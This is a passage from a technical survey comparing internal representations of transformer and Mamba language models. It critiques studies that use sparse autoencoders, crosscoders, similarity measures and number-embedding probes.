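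Wolfram and Schein found about the same similarity between models at every depth, but Gabriel and colleagues found much less in the middle layers. There, the correlation between two models' distances fell to between 0.33 and 0.45, compared with about 0.65 at the final layer.

Pooling could produce this difference. Gabriel and colleagues averaged over tokens because this seemed to avoid the giant first-token activation that spoiled some single-token methods. But the average still includes that activation. If a text has 10 tokens, and the first activation has length 1,000 while the others have length 1, the first contributes a vector of length 100 to the average and the other nine together contribute at most 0.9. The averages for different texts then point in almost the same direction and differ mainly in length, because longer texts dilute the giant vector more.

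Much of the 98% to 99.8% could therefore reflect how many tokens each text has. Gabriel and colleagues checked for an effect of text length, but they used cosine distances, which ignore a vector's magnitude. Leaving the first token out of the average would be a simple fix. Wolfram and Schein use only the last token of each text, so the first token's very large vector does not directly affect their comparison.

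Averaging may also explain part of Mamba's weaker match. Gabriel and colleagues found that Mamba's last-token activations separated the categories better than its averaged activations did, but they used the average to treat all the models alike.

The final layer is also unrepresentative for comparing architectures, because Mamba's activations were unusually sensitive to compression there and its advantage in effective rank disappeared. A study that reports only the final layer will find a large gap between Mamba and transformers that may be absent at 75% depth. The small gap at 75% doesn't prove that the two architectures agree closely, because Gabriel and colleagues found that models in general, including transformers, agreed less before the final layer.

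Gabriel and colleagues' 160 texts are enough to show that the models agree, but too few to show how many dimensions they share. Retrieval accuracy stopped improving at about 200 dimensions, but each space was built from only 128 texts, which span at most 127 dimensions after centring. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz have plenty of tokens for general text but few facts per relation, and this shortage matters most for whitened CKA. Gabriel and colleagues' nearest-neighbour comparison is about as coarse as Wolfram and Schein's, since each text's nearest neighbour is the closest 0.6% of the other 159 texts. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's is several times finer, so their high overlap is evidence of finer agreement, except where the neighbours are repetitions of the same word.

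## Matching individual features between architectures

Comparing Pythia and Mamba one feature at a time can identify the properties of the text that lead both models to group tokens alike. If Pythia has a feature for commas, or for passages about law, researchers can look for a Mamba feature that responds to the same thing. Similarity scores for whole activation spaces can show that the models group tokens alike, but they don't identify these properties.

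Each MLP neuron has its own nonlinear function, so it can have a meaning of its own, unlike a single entry of the residual stream. But neurons are hard to compare between transformers and Mamba, because Mamba has no separate MLP and one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Neurons rarely match even within one architecture. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 1% to 5% of neurons were universal across transformers trained from different random seeds.

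SAE features are easier to match than neurons. Both architectures have a residual stream on which to train an SAE, and an SAE tends to separate meanings that a neuron mixes together. Researchers can compare when a Pythia feature and a Mamba feature are active, but not the features' directions, because the two residual streams have unrelated axes. If two features are active on the same tokens, and strongly so on the same ones, they probably respond to the same thing.

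### Matching by correlation

Wang and colleagues applied this idea to Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M:

1. They trained one SAE on the residual stream after every block of both models. They left out the activations at the markers for the start and end of a text, so a giant activation at the start marker could not distort the training.
2. They ran both models on the same million tokens and recorded how active each feature was at each token.
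3. For each Pythia feature, they computed the Pearson correlation with every feature in every Mamba layer, and kept the highest.

If $f_i^P$ is the list of a Pythia feature's million activations and $f_j^M$ is the same for a Mamba feature, the score is

$$\rho_i = \max_j\, \mathrm{corr}\big(f_i^P, f_j^M\big)$$

Because there are 589,824 Mamba features, even a meaningless feature will correlate slightly with at least one of them. Wang and colleagues estimated this effect by matching Pythia's features against random SAEs of the same size and sparsity. With the random SAEs, the average best correlation had less than a 1% chance of exceeding 0.196.

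They also ran two reference conditions to estimate how high the score could realistically go. In one, they matched Pythia with another Pythia that had different starting weights and saw its training data in a different order. In the other, they matched two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia, so only the SAE training differed.

| Test | Pythia and Mamba | Two Pythias | Two sets of SAEs on one Pythia |
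|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText (2024 preprint) | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| SlimPajama (main result, ICLR 2025) | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| Program code from GitHub | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 |
| SlimPajama, TopK SAEs | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 |
| SlimPajama, models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 |

The preprint and the published paper give different headline figures because they use different text. (A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest feature activations at each token, where the original type penalises their sum.)

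In the main result, the score is 0.194 below 1 when only the SAE training changes. Switching to a second Pythia model lowers it by another 0.081, and switching to Mamba lowers it by a further 0.044. So only about a seventh of the total shortfall comes with the change of architecture, though the share is about a quarter in the 2.8-billion-parameter models.

Two opposing biases affect the estimate of 0.044. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so each Pythia feature has twice as many candidate matches in Mamba as in the second Pythia model, which raises the Mamba score. But Mamba was also trained with different settings, which probably lowers it.

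Neurons matched much less closely than SAE features. The average best correlation between Pythia's neurons and the values after Mamba's SiLU function was 0.291, compared with 0.078 for a random baseline. Fewer than 15% of neurons had a match above 0.4, while over 55% of SAE features had one above 0.7.

For more than 60% of Pythia's features, the best correlation in Mamba was within 0.05 of the best correlation in the second Pythia. Wang and colleagues describe these features as consistently present after the change of architecture. Some of them may not be, because a feature with a best correlation of only 0.15 in both models would also be counted. More than a quarter of Pythia's features had a correlation above 0.95 in Mamba, and these are the clearest cases.

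Most matches for Pythia's features lay at the same relative depth in Mamba, even though the search covered every Mamba layer. In the reverse search, from Mamba to Pythia, Mamba's first five layers mostly matched Pythia's first two. Wang and colleagues infer that simple features occupy a larger share of Mamba's layers than of Pythia's.

### A third architecture

They repeated the experiment with RWKV-169M, another recurrent language model. The average best correlations depend on the direction of the search:

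| Features from | Best match in Pythia | Best match in Mamba | Best match in RWKV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | 0.74 | – | 0.71 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.72 (a second Pythia) | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| RWKV-169M | 0.49 | 0.55 | – |

The average match between two models' features is not a reliable measure of how similar their architectures are, because it also depends on how easy the features are to match. On average, Mamba's features match Pythia's better than Pythia's features match those of another Pythia, even though Mamba cannot be more like Pythia than a second Pythia is. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Mamba having more of the simple features that match well. They suggest that RWKV's lower scores may come from SAE training or some unknown factor, and they decline to conclude that RWKV is less similar to a transformer than Mamba is.

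### Why simple features match best

Wang and colleagues inspected the matched pairs and found that features with a correlation near 1 were mostly very simple ones that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark, a digit or a word ending. Features with a broader theme mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. For example, one Pythia feature responds to particular kinds of intellectual work, such as hymns and treatises. Its best match in Mamba, with a correlation below 0.4, responds to long words related to books, videos and events. Most features with correlations below about 0.2 had no recognisable meaning.

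GPT-4o rated the complexity of each feature from examples of the text on which it was most active. Simpler features had better matches, both in Mamba and in the second Pythia model. The ratings are rough, though. On 64 features that human experts also rated, GPT-4o's scores explained only 29% of the variance in the human scores.

Part of the pattern comes from the Pearson correlation itself. Suppose two features are active on exactly the same small set of tokens, but their strengths on those tokens are unrelated. If the strengths have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ in both models, the correlation is approximately

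$$\rho \approx \frac{m^2}{m^2 + s^2}$$

A comma feature has almost the same strength at every comma, so $s$ is small and $\rho$ is close to 1. A feature for legal language is probably strong in some passages and weak in others. If $s$ is as large as $m$, the correlation is only 0.5, even though the two features are active on exactly the same tokens. A low score can therefore mean that the same concept has different strengths in the two models. Wang and colleagues say this prevented them from identifying any feature specific to one architecture.

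A high score can also be less informative when a feature depends only on the current token. A token's residual stream starts as its embedding, so a feature that detects commas needs no information from other tokens. Two models could share thousands of such features and still represent context very differently. Wang and colleagues subtract the score for the second Pythia from the score for Mamba, which cancels some of the effect of complexity. But single-token features score about 1 in both cases, so they pull the average difference towards zero. A fairer test of the two architectures would leave out every feature predictable from the current token alone. Repeating the whole experiment on untrained models would also help, because any matches there could not come from what the models had learned.

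### How reproducible SAE features are

Before concluding that Mamba lacks a feature, a researcher needs to know whether a second SAE trained on the same model would find that feature again, and often it would not. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of Pythia-160M's sixth MLP. Both SAEs received the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

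Both SAEs take the same vectors as input, so here their directions can be compared. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs every feature in one SAE with exactly one in the other so that the average cosine similarity is as high as possible. They did this once with the directions the SAEs use to detect features and once with the directions they use to rebuild the activation. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

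Only 42% of the features passed. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia MLP, about 35% of the features in each still appeared in none of the others. Some of these had clear meanings, so they weren't all noise. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activation space but doesn't give a complete list of the features a model uses.

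These figures look much worse than the 0.81 that Wang and colleagues found for two sets of SAEs, but they come from a stricter test. It compares directions and allows each feature only one partner, while a correlation search lets many features share a match. The type of SAE also matters. Paulo and Belrose found that the original type, which Wang and colleagues mainly used, was more reproducible than TopK. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues' score for two sets of SAEs fell from 0.806 to 0.726 when they used TopK.

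A feature's absence from a Mamba SAE is not evidence about Mamba if a second SAE trained on Pythia would also miss that feature. One remedy is to train several SAEs on each model, keep only the Pythia features that appear in all of Pythia's SAEs, and search for them in each of Mamba's. But this would favour common features, because the most frequently active features were also the ones that all nine SAEs shared.

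### Are 99.98% of Mamba's features aligned?

In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) compared Mamba-130M with Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They used one SAE from the middle of each model, with 12,288 features for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia.

They reduced each feature to a list of the tokens on which its activation was greater than zero. For every Mamba feature, they then searched for the Pythia feature with the highest Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is:

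$$J = \frac{|M \cap P|}{|M \cup P|}$$

Nagaraj and colleagues called a Mamba feature aligned if its best score was above 0.35. By this standard, 12,285 of the 12,288 features (99.98%) were aligned, which they present as preliminary support for the universality hypothesis.

The threshold has no independent justification. Nagaraj and colleagues chose it after seeing the scores, which all lay between 0.234 and 0.412, and they acknowledge that they had no null distribution to compare the scores with. The arithmetic below, which is not in their paper, shows why this matters.

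Suppose a Mamba feature is active on 38% of all tokens, and some Pythia feature is active on every token. The tokens they share are 38% of the total, and the tokens on which at least one is active are 100%, so $J = 0.38$. The Mamba feature counts as aligned even though the Pythia feature carries no information about when it is active. Two unrelated features that are each active on 55% of tokens do equally well:

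$$J = \frac{0.55^2}{0.55 + 0.55 - 0.55^2} \approx 0.38$$

A score of 0.38 is much stronger evidence of a match when features are rare, because two unrelated features that are each active on 1% of tokens would score only 0.005. If two equally common rare features scored 0.38, they would share 55% of the tokens on which each is active, which would be a real but moderate match.

| Pair of features | Jaccard similarity |
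|---|---|
| One active on 38% of tokens, one on every token | 0.38 |
| Unrelated, each active on 55% of tokens | 0.38 |
| Unrelated, each active on 1% of tokens | 0.005 |
| Each active on 1% of tokens, sharing 55% of them | 0.38 |

Nagaraj and colleagues do not report how often their features are active, so we can't tell which case applies. The narrow range of scores makes the first two cases more plausible. If the features were sparse, those for commas or digits should have nearly exact counterparts and score close to 1, as many features did in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Instead, the best match among all 12,288 features scored 0.412.

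A dense SAE could produce this pattern. If its features were active on 38% of tokens, about 4,700 would be active at once, far too many for the SAE to count as sparse. Most of those activations might be tiny, but a threshold of zero counts the faintest activation the same as the strongest, so a real comma feature could fail to match because it was also faintly active on thousands of other tokens.

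The result therefore doesn't show whether the two models share nearly all their features. A null baseline in the style of Gröger and colleagues would help answer this. Researchers could shift one model's activations by several thousand tokens and repeat the search. If the best scores were still near 0.38, the original scores would not be evidence of alignment.

Nagaraj and colleagues also examined one of the three features below the threshold. In Mamba it responded to table timestamps, slashes in web addresses, hyphens and capital letters in foreign words, while its closest match in Pythia responded only to the timestamps. They hypothesize that Mamba's limited memory forces it to combine unrelated formatting patterns. A simpler explanation, which they partly acknowledge, may be that their Mamba SAE has fewer than half as many features as the Pythia SAE and so has to merge more patterns. The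 SAE also reads the residual stream, so a mixed feature there is only indirect evidence that the recurrent state is short of memory.

### One dictionary for two models

Matching separately trained SAEs always mixes differences between the models with accidents of SAE training. A crosscoder avoids the matching step by training one dictionary on both models at once. It takes the activations of models A and B for the same piece of text, computes a single list of feature activations, and uses that list to rebuild both:

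$$f = \sigma\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\big(W_A x^A + W_B x^B\big)\right), \qquad \hat x^A = \sum_i f_i\, a_i, \qquad \hat x^B = \sum_i f_i\, b_i$$

Here $\sigma$ keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero. Feature $i$ has one direction in each model, $a_i$ and $b_i$, and their relative length indicates where the feature belongs:

$$R_i = \frac{\|a_i\|}{\|a_i\| + \|b_i\|}$$

A value near 0.5 means that both models use the feature, a value near 1 means that it contributes almost only to model A, and a value near 0 means that it contributes almost only to model B. Researchers also train crosscoders on several layers of a single model. According to Barez and colleagues, this can distinguish features that persist across layers from those that later layers modify.

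The crosscoder has a built-in bias towards shared features when it is used to compare models. It can use only a limited number of features at a time, and a shared feature reduces the error for both models, while an exclusive one reduces it for only one. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, addressed this with a dedicated-feature crosscoder, which divides the dictionary before training into features only for A, features only for B, and shared features. A feature reserved for A has $b_i = 0$ throughout, so it is never trained to reduce the error for B.

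Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, using a dictionary of 131,072 features. Because the models have different tokenizers, the researchers extended the text on each side until both had covered the same characters, and paired the activations there. Among the features reserved for Qwen, they found one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Adding its direction to Qwen's activations made the model produce propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and subtracting it led to a more truthful answer. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. In a second comparison, between GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, they found a feature in GPT-OSS that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text.

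To check that such features were exclusive, they fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to transfer each feature's direction. The Party-alignment and American-exceptionalism features received the highest exclusivity score, meaning the transferred direction did not produce the same behaviour in the other model. "Exclusive" here describes the representation, so both models may still have learned the concept.

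Most features in the exclusive parts did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. In tests on artificial data, the dedicated-feature crosscoder found more of the truly exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder, but it usually produced more false positives too. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false positives because they want a screening tool that misses little. The results also varied across three runs with different random seeds, with the Party-alignment feature appearing in all three and the American exceptionalism feature in only two.

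Researchers choose the size of the dictionary's exclusive parts, so that size cannot measure how much two models differ. Even two identical models would get a dictionary with exclusive features. To estimate how many features are really exclusive, a study would need a method that learns from the data which features are exclusive, as ordinary crosscoders do.

### Counting exclusive features

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, tried to make such a count for another architectural difference. They trained two small transformers from scratch on the same billion tokens of code, scientific papers and children's-style stories. One was a mixture-of-experts model and the other was dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token. A crosscoder on the third of the five layers divided the features very unevenly:

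| Type of feature | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the mixture-of-experts model | 910 | 4% |
| Only in the dense model | 3,226 | 14% |
| Shared | 18,940 | 82% |

Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the mixture-of-experts model learns fewer but more specialised features. However, they count a feature as belonging only to one model even if its direction in the other is almost 60% as long. The lengths did not fall into three separate groups, so a different cutoff would change the counts. If the dense model's activations were larger overall, its directions would also tend to be longer, and more features would seem to belong to it.

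Chaudhari and colleagues' test for shared features is also doubtful, because when two models have unrelated axes, we would expect a feature's directions in the two models, $a_i$ and $b_i$, to have a cosine near zero even if the feature is perfectly shared. An ordinary crosscoder classified many features with a near-zero cosine as shared, and they took this as a sign that it overestimates what the models have in common. They therefore forced some features to have the same direction in both models, which makes sense for a model and its fine-tuned copy but not for two models trained separately. The objection would be weaker if the two models shared some starting weights, since their axes might then be partly aligned.

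Every model in these crosscoder studies is a transformer. No published crosscoder appears to combine a transformer with a pure state space model such as Mamba.

### A shared dictionary that includes a hybrid

The closest work is a dictionary that includes a hybrid model. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one dictionary on four transformers of about a billion parameters: Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but each feature is meant to represent the same thing in all four. Training selects one set of active features for all four models, using all of them in half the steps and only one in the other half, so that researchers can later use the dictionary with a single model. The dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs did.

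Ognev and colleagues then froze the dictionary and attached Qwen3.5-2B, a hybrid in which three of every four blocks use linear attention, a kind of recurrent layer. They trained only a new encoder, decoder and bias terms. The hybrid reached 97% of the explained variance of its own separate SAE, slightly more than when they trained all five models together.

That figure is weaker evidence of shared features than it seems, because the new encoder and decoder could adapt freely to the hybrid. Agreement on which features are active is more informative. When 128 features were selected separately for each model on a given token, all five models shared about 60 of them on average. The typical correlation between a feature's activations in the hybrid and in the original models was 0.784, about the same as among the transformers.

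The training encouraged this agreement because it taught the hybrid's encoder to reproduce the features selected using the other models. But it could succeed only if the hybrid's residual stream contained the necessary information in a form that a linear map can extract, so the recurrent layers did not prevent the hybrid from representing much of what the transformers represent. The result may not extend to Mamba, because one in four of the hybrid's blocks still uses attention and the hybrid comes from the same developer as one of the original models.

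Models that share a feature may also use it differently. Ognev and colleagues measured how strongly each feature affects the output of the four original models, and the correlation between models averaged only 0.48.

A similar project suggests that not every model can join a shared space. In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) screened candidate models by fitting a linear map from each one's activations to Llama-3.2-3B's and testing how often the mapped activations identified the right text among 4,096. Every candidate scored either at least 90% or at most 5%, far from the 50% cutoff. The five models they went on to use were all transformers. Mamba-1.4B might pass, since it did well in Gabriel and colleagues' study on a much easier version of this test with only 32 texts, but this needs checking before anyone interprets a shared dictionary.

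Pythia and Mamba would be a convenient first pair for a crosscoder. The main technical risk is that one model's activations could dominate training. In Ognev and colleagues' comparison, an ordinary crosscoder explained only 23% of the variance in Gemma-3's activations, while an SAE trained on Gemma-3 alone explained 87%. Pythia's variance is much more concentrated than Mamba's, so researchers would at least have to rescale the activations and might also have to whiten them.

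Such a crosscoder would also need a baseline comparison between two Pythia models trained with different seeds. If that baseline produced nearly as many "exclusive" features as the comparison with Mamba, most of the exclusive features in the Mamba comparison would not be due to attention or recurrence. Wang and colleagues warn that a crosscoder may also list one concept as two exclusive features if the models respond most strongly to different examples of it. Checking whether pairs of exclusive features are active on overlapping sets of tokens, as well as whether their strengths correlate, would catch some of these cases.

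## Training experiments that vary the architecture and the data

Pythia and Mamba were both trained on the Pile with the same tokenizer and next-token prediction, and both have a residual stream. Any of these could cause a feature that the two models share, so comparing the finished models can't separate the possible causes. Adding other released models doesn't help much, because they differ from one another in size, data and training settings all at once.

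*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues) reports that different model families have equivalent wave-like patterns in their number embeddings, and that these embeddings are broadly interchangeable. But all these families learned from human text, where most numbers are in base ten. The match could come from the text, the training task or something in the networks.

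To find the cause, researchers train models from scratch and change one thing at a time. This is expensive, so the models are usually small. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) is an exception. It includes 64 training runs of transformers and linear recurrent models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, but it compares the models' abilities, not their activations. The most detailed controlled study of representations is *Convergent Evolution* (2026), in which Fu, Zhou and colleagues trained models of about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu.

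### Periodic patterns in number embeddings

Fu and colleagues study the embeddings of the integers from 0 to 999, each of which is a single token in the Llama 3 tokenizer. A model looks up embeddings before it applies any attention or recurrence, so the architecture can affect them only through training.

Write $e(n)$ for the embedding of the number $n$, and let $N = 1{,}000$. A Fourier transform measures how strongly the embeddings repeat at each frequency $\nu$:

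$$P(\nu) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\Big\|\sum_n \cos(2\pi\nu n)\, e(n)\Big\|^2 + \Big\|\sum_n \sin(2\pi\nu n)\, e(n)\Big\|^2\right)$$

Both sums run over all $N$ numbers. The power $P(\nu)$ is large if some part of the embedding repeats every $1/\nu$ numbers. For example, a component that depends on the last digit repeats every 10 numbers, and one that depends on whether the number is even repeats every 2.

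Every system that Fu and colleagues examined had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The systems included transformers such as GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, models without attention such as Mamba and FalconMamba, the hybrid Kimi Linear, and older word embeddings with no layers. The peaks also appeared when the researchers replaced each embedding with a single value, the number's frequency in the training text, probably because people write round numbers more often than others. So a peak at period 10 in both Mamba and a transformer may show only that both models learned which numbers are common.

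### Reading the remainder with a linear probe

A more demanding test is whether a linear probe can read $n \bmod T$, the remainder when $n$ is divided by $T$, from the embedding. For $T = 10$ this is the last digit. Fu and colleagues tested their probes on numbers left out of the probes' training data and reported Cohen's $\kappa$, which corrects accuracy for guessing:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}$$

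They compared a transformer with Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent design from 1997. All four had the same training text and tokenizer. They also compared two optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. These are the scores for the last digit, in percent:

| Architecture | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
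| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | not tested | near chance |

The four architectures had similar peaks, but a probe could read the last digit in only three of them. The transformer did best with Muon and Mamba-2 did best with AdamW, so Fu and colleagues' statement that the transformer did best is true only with Muon. Changing the optimizer moved the transformer's score by 13 points, more than the gap between the transformer and either modern recurrent model under the same optimizer. These results are therefore no evidence of a general advantage for attention.

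A probe can also score low when the information is present. In the transformer trained with Muon, $\kappa$ was 85.4 for the last digit but only 63.5 for the remainder after division by 5, although the last digit determines that remainder. The last-digit probe was right for 87% of numbers, while the direct probe for the remainder was right for 71%. The geometry may explain this. If the ten digits lie in order on a circle, digits with the same remainder, such as 0 and 5, are on opposite sides, and a linear classifier cannot group all these pairs correctly. It needs a separate component with period 5, which may be weaker.

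### Why a peak is not enough

Fu and colleagues prove that periodic power is necessary for a probe to succeed but not sufficient. Let $\Phi_T$ be the total power at period $T$ and its harmonics:

$$\Phi_T = \sum_{\ell=1}^{T-1} P(\ell/T)$$

This equals $N$ times the variance between the average embeddings of the $T$ classes, where a class contains all numbers with the same remainder. If $\Phi_T$ is zero, the averages coincide and a logistic regression probe does no better than chance, though some other linear classifier might if the classes are skewed in different ways. However large $\Phi_T$ is, there are embeddings with that value for which no linear classifier does noticeably better than chance.

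A small version of their construction uses the numbers 0 to 9 and asks whether each is even or odd. Each embedding is a single value, $e(n) = (n \bmod 2) + B\lfloor n/2 \rfloor$, where $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor$ is $n/2$ rounded down:

| $B$ | Even numbers | Odd numbers | Power at period 2 | Best linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 | 2.5 | 100% |
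| 2 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 2.5 | 60% |

The two class averages differ by 1 in both rows, so the power is the same. But with $B = 2$, even and odd numbers alternate along the line, and no single cut separates them. With 1,000 numbers, the best cut classifies only 501 correctly.

This example proves the point about power, but it doesn't have a peak when $B = 2$. The embedding is then just the number itself, and the power at the neighbouring frequency of 0.4 is slightly higher, at about 2.8. For a more realistic example, suppose 1,000 numbers have embeddings of $+0.1$ if even and $-0.1$ if odd, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The power at period 2 will be about 11 times the power elsewhere, because the Fourier transform pools the small difference over all 1,000 numbers. A probe has to classify each number separately, so even the best threshold will be right only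 about 54% of the time.

The LSTM seems to show a similar pattern. It had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but its ratio of between-class to within-class variance, measured along the best direction, was about a hundred times smaller. Fu and colleagues attribute this to very uneven variation within each class, which hides the periodic signal.

The LSTM's failure is still weaker than the one in the theorem. The LSTM's embeddings have 1,024 entries and there are only 1,000 numbers, so some linear classifier almost certainly gets every number right. A probe's chance accuracy on new numbers means only that what it learned from the other numbers did not generalise.

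### What the LSTM lacks

Recurrence cannot explain the LSTM's result, because Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet are recurrent too. Depth does not seem to matter either, since an LSTM with 4 layers did no better than one with 12.

The LSTM also had no residual connections. When Fu and colleagues added them, giving the LSTM a residual stream, $\kappa$ rose from chance to 85 for even and odd numbers and to 39 for the last digit. The variation within classes also became more uniform, as the ratio between its largest and smallest variance fell from 8,569 to 1,048.

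Adding a residual stream to a third architecture produced some of the similarity found between transformers and Mamba, so part of that similarity may come from the residual stream they share. This may be because a residual stream gives the training signal a direct path from the output back to the embeddings, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

The LSTM with residual connections still scored well below the transformer on last digits, and the remaining gap has several possible causes. The original LSTM had 101 million parameters outside its embeddings, compared with 185 to 189 million in the other models. It also had no normalisation, and it used the same learning rate as the others, which may not have suited it. *Physics of Language Models* reports tuned learning rates in its comparisons, and tuning the LSTM's learning rate would make its result easier to interpret.

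Training can set every entry of an embedding matrix, so all the models could have stored the same number embeddings. The LSTM therefore had the capacity to store them but failed to learn them. *Physics of Language Models* likewise points out that pretraining may not find a computation even if the architecture can represent it.

### Released models

Fu and colleagues also probed eight released models with between 124 million and 671 billion parameters. All of them, including Mamba-2.8B and FalconMamba-7B, had near-perfect scores for periods 2, 5 and 10. Scores for the remainder after division by 3 varied much more:

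| Model | $\kappa$ for $n \bmod 3$ |
|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8B | 99.4 |
| FalconMamba-7B | 48.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.8 |

Mamba-2.8B scores higher than Llama-3.2-1B on multiples of 3, but FalconMamba's score makes it unlikely that state space models represent them better in general. The table doesn't show whether size, data or something else is responsible for the difference.

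A further test used numbers up to 999,999, which take two or three tokens. Fu and colleagues call this a harder test because the model has to carry information between tokens. Probes on the middle-layer activation at the last token had high scores for remainders after division by 10, 100 and 1,000 in both architectures. These scores are weak evidence that either architecture combined the tokens, because the Llama 3 tokenizer splits a six-digit number into two groups of three digits, and the last group alone determines all three remainders. The remainder after division by 7 also depends on the first group, and probes for it stayed near chance in all seven models tested.

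### Changing the training text

To find out what in the text makes last digits readable, Fu and colleagues trained the same transformer with Muon under several restrictions:

| Change | $\kappa$ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers in each segment | 77.2 |
| At most 2 numbers in each segment | 53.0 |
| At most 1 number in each segment | 45.0 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
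| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Context of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped for those in other documents | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced at random | near chance |

The segment experiments left the text unchanged but blocked attention between segments, so that numbers in different segments could not interact. The context experiments cut each sequence of 1,024 tokens into short windows. The swap replaced a document's numbers with a run of numbers from elsewhere, which kept the number sequences realistic but broke their connection to the surrounding words. The random replacement preserved only each number's frequency.

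The peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 remained after every change, even the random replacement, so number frequencies alone are enough to produce the shared spectrum. The last digits are readable only with context, which comes partly from the surrounding words and partly from other numbers. The word "roughly", for instance, is more likely to come before 50 than before 53.

We can't add up the rows to see how much each source contributes, because the restrictions overlap. A window of two tokens rarely contains two numbers, so it removes most interaction between numbers as well as most of the surrounding text. The transformer limited to one number per segment, which had no interaction between numbers, still learned more from the text than word2vec, an older method that learns one vector per word from the words around it. The transformer scored 45.0 and word2vec scored 29.3.

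Readable digits may also help a model learn addition. When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned two of these transformers on addition, the one trained on normal text learned much faster than the one trained on text with randomly replaced numbers. But the second model had never seen a number in a sensible context, so its embeddings may not be the only reason it was slower.

### The tokenizer and the number base

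Probes can also recover remainders from models that were not trained on text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on addition problems alone. With numbers of up to nine digits, which take up to three tokens, probes for periods 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect under both optimizers. When every number and sum was below 1,000, and so fitted in one token, the probes stayed near chance and the spectrum varied with the optimizer and random seed.

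The difference comes from how long addition works. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are matching groups of three digits, the corresponding group in the answer is

$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the carry, either 0 or 1. If the last groups are 700 and 600, for example, the model has to output 300 and carry 1. It must therefore learn an operation that wraps around at 1,000, which periodic embeddings suit well. Sums that stay below 1,000 never wrap around. In a further test with six-digit addition, the periodic structure appeared when the tokenizer split numbers into groups of three digits, but not when most numbers had a token of their own.

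The number base also changed the result. In base 15, only the remainders for 3, 5 and 15 were readable, and in base 16 none were. Fu and colleagues explain that 10 and 15 are products of two smaller numbers with no common factor, which lets the model split the problem into two smaller ones, while 16 is not. This explanation fits the results, but three bases are little evidence for a general rule. Training on base 9, which also cannot be split this way, and base 14, which can, would be a good test.

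Two models could have similar number embeddings for different reasons, one from learning on ordinary text and the other from learning long addition. Pythia and Mamba share a tokenizer, which removes one possible source of difference but may also make them more alike than two models with different tokenizers would be.

### Overlap in data and tasks

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) studied shared data and shared tasks more generally in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*. They trained pairs of models, varying how many training examples each pair had in common. In other experiments, they varied how much of the task the pair shared, using images labelled by colour, shape and digit. The models included small image classifiers, image autoencoders and small transformers, and the main similarity measure was CKA.

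More overlap of either kind usually went with higher similarity, but there were exceptions. The later conference version, *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, finds clear evidence of this pattern in image and text classification and weaker trends in models that generate text. Pythia and Mamba generate text, so the stronger results may not apply to them.

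Li and colleagues compared only models of the same architecture, so their experiments can't show whether sharing data matters more than sharing an architecture. A direct test would train transformers and Mamba models on each half of the Pile and compare all the pairs. If a transformer and a Mamba model trained on the same half matched better than two transformers trained on different halves, the text would matter more than the architecture. The existing comparisons between Pythia and Mamba use models trained on the same data and task, so their similarity is probably close to the highest this pair could reach.

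### What the text alone can produce

We can sometimes predict the geometry of embeddings from the text without training a large model. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) does this for the months of the year, which language models arrange in a circle.

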